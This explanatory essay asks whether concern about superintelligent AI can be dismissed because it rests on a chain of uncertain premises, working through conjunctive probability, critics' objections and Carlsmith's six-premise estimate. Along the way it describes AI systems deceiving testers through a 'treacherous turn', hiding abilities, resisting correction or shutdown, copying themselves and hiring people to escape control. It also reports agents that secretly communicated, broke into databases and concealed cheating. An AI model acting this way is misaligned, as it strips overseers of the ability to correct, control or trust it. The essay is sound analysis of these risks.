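# Should Concern About Superintelligence Be Dismissed Because It Rests on Many Uncertain Premises?

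## The question, the usual premises, and how probabilities combine

Some AI researchers, philosophers and company executives think that AI could one day become far more capable than people and cause human extinction, or something about as bad. A common objection is that this would happen only if machines surpass us, they pursue the wrong things, and nobody manages to stop them. Critics consider each of these conditions doubtful, and the combination more doubtful still. In a dialogue with the commentator Richard Hanania, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that the argument for concern "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker granted that AI has real dangers but still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

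The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls a related fault a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take up in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. A writer begins with "if this were to happen", describes the consequences, and then treats them as something governments have to deal with, though nobody has shown that the condition is true.

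Defenders reply that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued this at a public event in Montreal in April 2026. The writer Cory Doctorow, who sat on the same panel, recalls in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026) that Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it wildly irresponsible to do nothing. To Doctorow this sounded like Pascal's wager, the old argument that one should believe in God because the possible gain is boundless and the possible loss is small. He thinks worrying about intelligent machines is "at best a distraction" from what corporations already do with the technology they have.

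### Where the worry came from, and what the words mean

Concern about superintelligence is decades old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature is about that condition. The best-known treatment is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues, among other things, that almost any final goal would give an AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

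Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, correctly warns that the word has no precise definition, but the vagueness mostly affects borderline cases. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, compares it to the vagueness of "bigger". People can argue about whether a short fat man is bigger than a tall thin one, but everyone agrees that a cruise ship is bigger than both. "Greatly exceeds" is meant to pick out similarly clear cases.

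Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia in the second category. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term for extinction because most of the public discussion is about that. The choice affects probability estimates, because the more outcomes a definition includes, the more likely it is that one of them happens.

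People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI their p(doom). Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports Alexander's as between one in five and one in three. GZERO Media's September 2026 commentary *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* gives a figure of around 10% for Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. The two estimates are hard to compare because Hubinger was talking about the next decade and Alexander has set no date.

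### Six links

A chain of premises is a series of claims that must all be true for one particular argument to reach its conclusion. The usual argument for working on superintelligence now has six links:

1. AI comes to surpass humans broadly.
2. It does so soon enough to matter now.
3. It pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend, which is what the field calls misalignment.
4. People fail to stop or correct it.
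5. The result is a permanent catastrophe.
6. Something useful can be done about it today.

Most of the traditional reasoning supports the middle of this list, and Swoboda and colleagues lay it out step by step. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. An AI with a badly specified goal will tend to protect itself and the goal, because it will not achieve the goal if people switch it off or alter it. So it may resist when people notice the mistake and try to correct it. If it has meanwhile improved itself into a superintelligence, it can foresee their attempts and counter them.

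Other writers divide the same argument differently. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, which the list above includes in its third item. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, defended the case in June 2026 as three claims: godlike AI is coming soon, we won't align the first such systems, and the outcome is lethal even with aligned ones. Yet Shapira's *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* lists eleven "stops" at which a listener might leave the argument, and links to a longer version with 83. The number of "ifs" a critic counts therefore depends partly on how finely someone chose to divide the argument.

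### How probabilities combine

Logicians call the joint truth of several claims a conjunction. Working out how probable one is takes conditional probability: the probability of a claim given that certain other claims are true. A traveller might have a 2% chance of missing a connecting flight when the first plane leaves on time, and a 60% chance given that it leaves an hour late. The product rule puts these conditional probabilities in a row:

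P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose three claims are each 50% likely when considered alone. If they are independent, learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The conditional probabilities are then also 50%, and the chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This is also the chance that three fair coins all land heads.

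Now suppose that the claims are either all true or all false. Three newspapers print the same agency report, which is as likely to be right as wrong. If one paper is right, so are the other two, so the probability that all three are right is 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 50%. Each claim still has a 50% probability, but the conjunction is four times as probable as it would be if the claims were independent. Partial dependence can give a probability in between, such as 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%. The conjunction's probability can't exceed 50% here, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable member. It can fall below 12.5%, even to zero, if the claims tend to exclude one another.

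The six links clearly depend on one another, and this dependence can make a given link more or less likely. For the fourth, the product rule requires the probability that people fail against a system that already surpasses them broadly and has goals they did not intend. Whether engineers can switch off a chatbot today is irrelevant to that probability. Those conditions make failure more likely, and an early arrival probably does too, because it leaves less time to prepare. But in *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) considers a sceptic who expects many smaller problems along the way, and expects people to deal with them as they dealt with the ozone hole. If misalignment appears early and in weak systems, people may be better prepared for it in strong ones. The product rule allows for both effects but does not determine which is larger. People also dispute whether those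 who make these estimates tend to err in a particular direction.

The rule also shows that splitting a premise into smaller ones doesn't by itself lower the total probability. Suppose someone gives 40% to the claim that an advanced AI will pursue unintended goals. A friend splits this into two claims, that the AI has goals of its own (80%) and that, if it does, they are unintended (50%). The chain now has one more link, but 0.8 × 0.5 is still 40%. The critic is right, though, that adding a requirement the old list left out can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. The total for a long chain is also very sensitive to the probability given to each link. If each of six links has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the total is about 1.6%, but at 80% each it is about 26%.

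The points above apply to conjunctions, in which every claim must be true. A disjunction requires only that at least one claim be true, so it is at least as probable as its most probable claim. For the same three claims, each with a 50% probability, the chance that at least one is true is 87.5% if they are independent (100% minus the 12.5% chance that all are false) and 50% if they are either all true or all false. Adding a claim never raises the probability of a conjunction and never lowers that of a disjunction.

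Writers on AI risk have used both conjunctive and disjunctive models. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for a conjunctive model, in which six conditions must all hold, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares for a disjunctive one, in which any of several conditions would be enough. The entry calls both models simplifications. That seems fair, since Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two main routes to extinction in the literature, one through AI with the wrong goals and another through accident or misuse.

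In Nielsen's example of misuse, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. The AI does what its user intended, so the third link is false, but the catastrophe may still happen. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible and don't consider other routes. But his own route is also a conjunction. Such a virus has to be biologically possible, somebody has to want it, and the AI's safeguards and the controls on laboratories and DNA-making equipment have to fail or be missing. The overall risk includes every chain that could lead to catastrophe, so a low probability for one chain doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

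### Improbable and low in priority

Critics often say both that an AI catastrophe is unlikely and that it should not be a priority. In a 2024 newspaper interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said it takes the focus away from what matters now. Bareis and colleagues end their review by calling these futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority. But deciding how likely a catastrophe is does not settle how much effort it deserves, or vice versa.

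Most people who insure a house against fire don't expect it to burn down. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) takes a similar view of AI. It doubts that AI will exterminate anyone, but says that even unlikely risks deserve to be taken seriously and recommends outside audits and continuous monitoring.

The reverse combination is also possible, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet, and the reward is so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Someone deciding how to spend the next year needs to know the chance that their work that year will make the difference, which can be minute even if the catastrophe is likely.

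The usual tool for decisions under uncertainty is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is 80 million lives. The expected benefit of a programme to prevent it depends on how much the programme lowers that chance, so lowering it to 0.9% saves eight million lives in expectation, while leaving it at 1% saves none, however bad the catastrophe would be.

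For this reason, multiplying all six links together does not give a p(doom). The second and sixth are about whether to act now. If nothing useful can be done today, the problem is less worth working on, but the catastrophe is no less likely. Multiplying all six therefore understates the probability that catastrophe ever happens, because it treats the possibility that we are helpless to prevent it as a reason to think it less likely.

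A critic needs further premises, including a view of the stakes, to get from "improbable" to "deserves less effort than present dangers". *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who compares an AI escaping a laboratory and killing millions with a virus doing the same, and says the virus is plainly the one to worry about. He may well be right, but his comparison depends only on probability because he assumes millions of deaths in both cases. If one of the two could kill everyone, the comparison would also have to account for the difference in harm.

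The case for acting now also depends on timing and on the benefits and drawbacks of each measure. If superintelligence is fifty years off, waiting may do little harm, unless the preparations themselves take decades. Confining AI agents to a sealed test environment costs a company something, but it also guards against ordinary accidents, so it may be worthwhile even if superintelligence never comes. Halting development would have far greater drawbacks, since it would also give up or delay the benefits of AI, so it needs a correspondingly stronger case.

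The last issue is whether work on superintelligence competes for resources with work on present harms. Present harms are damage that AI already does or plainly can do now, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and unsafe deployment. GZERO Media mentions one that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, China's use of its AI to surveil the Uyghur minority. Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so attention to one imagined future must be taken from another or from a present problem. That would be true if total attention were fixed and work on future and present harms did not overlap. The claim is about how newspapers, legislatures and research funders behave, so no estimate of the probability of doom can establish it.

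## The case for dismissal: too many unproven steps

Philosophers raised this objection about other technologies before anyone applied it to superintelligence. Nordmann's complaint about foreshortened conditionals comes from his 2007 article "If and Then", which is about nanotechnology. Ethicists were then debating what society should do if brain implants or molecular machines gave some people extraordinary powers, and Nordmann thought they were too quick to forget the "if". He also worried that ethicists who spent their limited time on imaginary implants were neglecting the research that was actually under way.

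The web developer Maciej Cegłowski turned the objection on AI in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He thought the idea caught clever people because each step towards it sounds reasonable. He listed six:

1. Brains exist, so thinking machines are possible.
2. The brain runs on ordinary physics, with no quantum mystery that a computer couldn't imitate.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible besides ours.
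4. There is plenty of room above human intelligence.
5. A machine could think at the speed of a computer.
6. It could improve its own design.

Cegłowski said that anyone who accepts all six premises ends up with disaster. He attacked some of them directly but also recommended looking at the believers from the outside. If people in robes and beads, living in a remote compound, offer you an argument you can't refute, he argued, you are still right to suspect a cult.

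The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, replied to the talk in 2017. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* lists 22 criticisms from the talk, half about the argument and half about how it looks from outside. Cegłowski had mentioned a brilliant roommate who did little but play World of Warcraft, and suggested that a brilliant machine might be just as unambitious. MIRI replied that engineers may be able to build machines with limited aims, but that somebody has to work out how, because companies profit from systems that get more done. In response to the outside criticisms, MIRI said that most people who believed they could fly were wrong, but that it would have been a mistake to dismiss the Wright brothers for that reason.

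One of Cegłowski's points partly weakens his own case. He asked how we are supposed to program ethics into a machine that improves itself when we can't even build a secure webcam. This is a good reason to doubt the sixth link of the chain in the previous section, that safety research will succeed. But it is also a reason to expect people to lose control of such a machine, which makes the fourth link more probable. MIRI agreed that nobody should plan on getting everything right on the first attempt, and recommended giving advanced systems limited tasks and designing them to tolerate errors.

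Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published a different list in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He wrote that believers in superhuman AI make five assumptions: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He found no evidence for any of them and compared the belief to a religious one. Kelly didn't include the assumption that machines would pursue the wrong goals, which a critic who shares his doubts could add.

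### The objection in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter instead. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report on the letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he called such debates a spectator sport. He also said that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser, an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants to address them with careful engineering, independent oversight and human control. According to its subtitle, Pinker's November essay explains the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

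Pinker also complains in the letter that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a single scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will presumably be better still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should level off just short of human ability. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also reminded Pinker of an argument they had both joined in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down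 two and added another. GPT-4 could, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

This strongly supports the first link, that AI comes to surpass humans broadly, but it has less bearing on the rest of Pinker's complaint. Even a machine that surpasses every human mathematician may need slow experiments to determine whether a new virus spreads or a new weapon works, and those experiments give people time to notice.

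Other critics wrote for a wider public. Salon advised readers in September to be sceptical of "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals". In the magazine *Reason*, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chilson complained that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers a "daisy chain" of thought experiments.

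In July, Persuasion published a computer industry veteran's reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence. The essayist names three "pillars" of the case for doom and rejects them all. The first is that we can measure intelligence objectively and compare machines with people. The second is that machines will soon improve themselves without limit. The essayist replies that programs have helped to write programs since the days of Fortran, and that nearly every real process eventually stops improving. The third is that machines will spontaneously develop their own goals.

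In November, Breakthrough Journal published *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic ones. They recommend examining how each supposed catastrophe would actually happen, including the assumptions and arithmetic behind it. When they have done this in the past, the new danger has usually turned out to closely resemble an old one, with remedies more readily available than either side had admitted.

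These critics draw on four different arguments: that the probabilities of many doubtful steps multiply to a small number, that detail makes a story seem more likely than it is, that no observation could refute the believers, and that people will have several chances to intervene. A reply to one argument may not answer the others.

### Many doubtful steps

Nobody has records for estimating how likely people are to fail to control a machine much cleverer than themselves, whereas an engineer who puts a bridge's chance of collapse at one in a thousand can point to records of other bridges. Pinker also complained, in the passage that Marginal Revolution excerpted, that such reasoning ignores the many nuisances of the human and physical world. Parts arrive late, equipment breaks, and neighbours get suspicious. Someone who leaves these out may think each step easier than it is.

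Pinker is also right that the chain "exponentiates our ignorance", because uncertainty about each link compounds. If a forecaster can't tell whether each of the six links has a probability of 50% or 80%, the probability that all six hold could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 26%.

But someone who is ignorant in this way has no more right to 1.6% than to 26%. A low total requires positive reasons to think that some of the links are improbable, and the lack of proof is not such a reason. Nobody can prove that a large earthquake will strike Japan in the next fifty years, yet it would be odd to call one unlikely. (Some critics conclude that nobody can give a probability at all, which is a separate view from the view that the probability is low.)

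The critics' lists also contain premises that are stronger than the argument needs. Kelly and the *Persuasion* essayist both deny that intelligence can grow without limit. But machine intelligence could level off far above ours and still be dangerous, and Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually. A machine also doesn't have to invent its own goals to be dangerous. In the story of King Midas, the trouble came from the king's own wish. The critics may still be right to reject the weaker premises, but they need to argue against those separately.

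*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides evidence on whether people who worry about AI rely on longer chains of premises. The study counted the premises in a large collection of arguments, drawn from transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unspoken ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

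The collection contains 1,943 conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average, optimistic ones on 5.47 and neutral ones on 5.33. Pessimistic conclusions still had about half a premise more than neutral ones after the researchers controlled for topic, date and the speaker's profession and gender.

This gives the critics very little support. On average, the pessimists' arguments have only about 0.4 more premises than the optimists'. Even if every premise were a required step with an 80% probability, a chain of the pessimists' average length would have a 27% probability of holding, and one of the optimists' would have 30%. The averages also cover all the risks and effects of AI that guests discussed, including jobs and companionship, so they don't measure the case for existential risk in particular.

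A longer list of premises isn't always a weaker argument, either. In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues pair Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun's conclusion has fifteen premises and Yampolskiy's has eight. But LeCun's premises form three parallel routes to his conclusion, so they don't all have to be true. Someone who gives three reasons for a belief has more premises than someone who gives one, and usually has a stronger case. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length, and they don't judge whether anyone's premises are true.

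Their other results are more useful to the critics. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the disagreements that led to the others. About two thirds of these were about forecasts or causes. Only 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values. So, as the critics say, most of the disputed steps can't yet be settled by looking up the answer, although optimists need premises of this kind too.

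### Detail that makes a story convincing

Some critics suspect that people find the danger believable because they have seen it in films. *Salon* mentions *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and the *Persuasion* essayist calls the scenario a science fiction trope. Psychologists have found that such suspicion can be justified. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they named the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of claims more probable than one of those claims alone.

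The best known of them describes a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Some of them may have taken plain "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. When the experimenters added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" for another group, 57% still made the mistake.

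Professionals made it too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. The typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. Their typical answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high, because the invasion gave the countries a reason to break off relations.

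A story about an AI takeover can work in the same way. "An AI hacks a laboratory, bribes a technician and releases a virus" may seem more likely than "an AI causes a catastrophe", though it must be less likely. Readers persuaded of the danger by such stories should lower their estimates of how likely those particular stories are. But the experiments compare a detailed claim with a more general one, and they don't show how probable the general claim is. Linda may well be a bank teller. Similarly, the virus story may be very improbable even if catastrophe by some route is not.

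The two *Breakthrough Journal* writers examine the details of scenarios from a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to rule out ways that AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everyone. It thought an AI could plausibly cause extinction by deliberately heating the climate, because it might secretly produce enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

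The question is fair, but the answer isn't necessarily reassuring. The climate scenario fails if such an AI couldn't take over the factories, but if it could, the nuclear scenario becomes possible too. The writers would also rather discuss catastrophes in general than use extinction as the test, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. The chain of premises then no longer requires the harm to be permanent.

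### Claims that no observation could refute

The investor Marc Andreessen objected on the same podcast that arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypotheses and are therefore closer to religion than to science. The legal scholar John Danaher had already made a more careful version of this objection in his 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which compared a step in Bostrom's reasoning with one that some believers make in defence of God.

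The believers are responding to the problem of evil. In one example, a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody ever knows. The argument is that the deer's suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They say God knows far more than we do and may have reasons we can't understand.

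In the debate about AI, critics propose keeping the machine in a sealed environment, testing it many times in realistic situations, and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that the machine could make what he calls a treacherous turn. If a machine with unfriendly goals is clever enough, it will see that behaving well is the way to get out, so it will behave well until people are too weak to stop it. It might also hide some of its abilities, or even accept its own destruction if it predicts that the engineers will then build a similar machine with similar goals. Danaher notes that in both debates the defender appeals to a mind much greater than ours to block an ordinary inference from experience.

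Danaher sympathises with the worry about AI and thinks legitimate concern can survive his criticism. But he finds it unclear whether any amount of good behaviour by an AI would satisfy Bostrom. Philosophers often argue that taking sceptical theism seriously would undermine many of our other beliefs and practices. Danaher thinks taking the treacherous turn seriously might have similar effects, and that people could see this either as refuting Bostrom's view or as another reason to fear such machines. He wants clearer standards for judging what is possible or probable for a superintelligence.

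Probability theory supplies part of such a standard. If catching a machine in a deception would make the danger more probable, then looking carefully and finding none must make it less probable, at least slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a 30% chance of having unfriendly goals, that an unfriendly machine would reveal them in testing half the time, and that a friendly one would never appear unfriendly. If the machine passes the test, the probability that it is unfriendly falls to about 18%. It would stay at 30% only if an unfriendly machine never gave itself away, so the treacherous turn makes good behaviour worthless as evidence only for a machine that deceives perfectly. Weaker machines should sometimes fail to deceive, and people can look for those failures.

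Some related behaviour has already appeared. *Breakthrough Journal* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents secretly communicated through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It says that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that the agents then applied what they had learned to new tasks, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. That explanation is plausible, and it makes the incident less mysterious. It also describes how a machine can come to deceive people without anyone intending it, which is a good part of what the third link requires. On the podcast, Yudkowsky said the critical point comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of confinement or get around security. People can test for at least the earlier stages of that, so Andreessen's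 objection is too sweeping.

### Chances to step in

The remaining argument accepts that superintelligence is possible and that its goals may conflict with ours, but holds that people can stop it at several points. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The shortest version they quote is from a book by Pinker, who wrote that one can always imagine an all-powerful and malevolent computer, and that the way to deal with the threat is "don't build one".

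Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a longer version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that an AI depends on us for electricity, chips and data centres, so a sensible superintelligence would want to preserve us, much as we want to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could survive without us only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many opportunities to reconsider before building one. To kill on a large scale, it would also need access to weapons, which governments can refuse. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would surely notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious users.

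LeCun expects machines to reach the level of a cat well before they reach ours, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, just as they made jet engines safe through decades of adjustments. He also argues that many organisations will be building AI at the same time, and that people can use the good systems against any that go wrong. The *Persuasion* essayist similarly argues that an AI that can help design a deadly virus can also help develop the vaccine.

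The arithmetic now supports the critics if the chances to stop a disaster are independent. If people have five such chances, each with a 50% probability of success regardless of the others, the probability that all five fail is about 3%. But one cause could defeat several of them. A company that ignores a warning because its rivals are close behind has the same reason to ignore the next one. If the five chances succeed or fail together, the probability that they all fail is 50%.

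Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence, and they have little faith in the later ones. By definition, such a machine would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places, so that no single switch would turn it off. Some of this assumes a lot. Breaking into a network doesn't produce chips or repair a power station, and Richards and colleagues are right that a machine would need people for such work for some time. But a machine could need people and still control them. As MIRI pointed out to Cegłowski, anyone with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire staff, and the staff need not know who their employer is.

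Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before construction more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. New abilities have often surprised AI developers, who still understand little about how their systems work internally. Agreement is also hard. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined. A defender of the argument can answer that the models of 2023 were not dangerous enough to justify stopping, and that companies would behave differently if they were.

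Yampolskiy objects that people can learn from their mistakes in ordinary engineering, but an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, and traced their differences to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good systems can contain bad ones, and whether the past success of countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that nobody could recover from. If LeCun is right about all three, the danger is much smaller than Yampolskiy thinks. Even then, somebody has to build the safeguards and watch for warning signs, so the argument from checkpoints is a better reason to lower the estimate of the risk than to ignore the risk.

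## The case for concern: a long chain can still leave a serious risk

A person can accept the critics' method and still end up worried. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for concern into six premises, expressed doubts about all of them, and multiplied his probabilities. The result was about 5%, which he found "disturbingly substantive".

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered only one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He left out deliberate misuse and the last premise in the usual chain, that something useful can be done today.

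### Six premises and their numbers

Carlsmith writes about systems he calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems, which need not be superintelligent, outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

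Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, as the product rule requires.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
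| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives little argument for the first number. It comes from his forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion, and he invites readers who disagree to use their own number.

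He gives 80% to the second premise because he expects planning and an understanding of the world to be useful, or even necessary, for many tasks people want AI to do. Training might also produce these abilities whether or not anyone asked for them. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow tools do the work instead. He admits that people are often too sure that a task needs a particular ability.

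Carlsmith is torn on the third premise and gives it a 40% probability. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't choose a system's aims directly or understand them well. That makes it hard to build a system that would be safe in every conceivable situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities and watch what it does. They also have good reasons not to release something they suspect is dangerous. A system could fool them by pretending to be safe, but only if it cares about what happens after its release, has enough to gain from being released, and doesn't get caught. Carlsmith isn't sure how often all three conditions would hold. Even without deception, a company may overrate its control over a profitable system, or release one it knows is dangerous because a rival is about to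 release its own.

If the third premise is true, dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, so he thinks it fairly likely (65%) that somebody uses them and causes at least a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He doesn't go higher because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, because the systems might be too limited to do so much harm, and because companies and governments badly want to avoid mistakes of that size. He would go lower if he were less pessimistic about international cooperation, and he cites climate change as a reason for that pessimism.

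Carlsmith gives most weight to the view that people will step in when he assesses the fifth premise. He thinks it more likely than not that they would regain control even after a trillion dollars of damage. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build fewer reactors, and the world has so far held back from cloning people. Frightening AI failures could likewise lead to recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. But he also sees that AI's abilities might grow too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents. Safe systems might cost more or do less, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones. And the treacherous turn might come years after a system's release, once some other crisis had made people too weak to resist.

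Carlsmith assigns the sixth premise a probability of 95%. Someone might reject it in the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine will come to want what is good. Carlsmith responds with the example of a machine programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. He allows that sharing power with AI may one day be right, but he wants people to choose that deliberately.

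### How much the 5% can bear

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases in which one of his premises is false but the outcome is the same. Somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on his probability for this one route.

He also tested how much the answer depends on his choices. With low estimates for each premise the total fell to about 1%, and with high ones it rose to about 40%. His own best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he regrouped the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the six-premise result. It also can't settle whether people who estimate step by step tend to get totals that are too low.

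Carlsmith had two more general doubts, which he tried to allow for in his numbers. The whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already shared the concern. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed, and later events have provided evidence about some of the premises he had to guess at, so neither 5% nor 10% is a reliable figure for the risk in late 2026. But his estimate still shows that the total risk can be worrying without much certainty about the premises. Most of his reservations were ones a critic could have raised. He thought the third and fifth premises were each more likely false than true, and he gave only one premise more than 80%.

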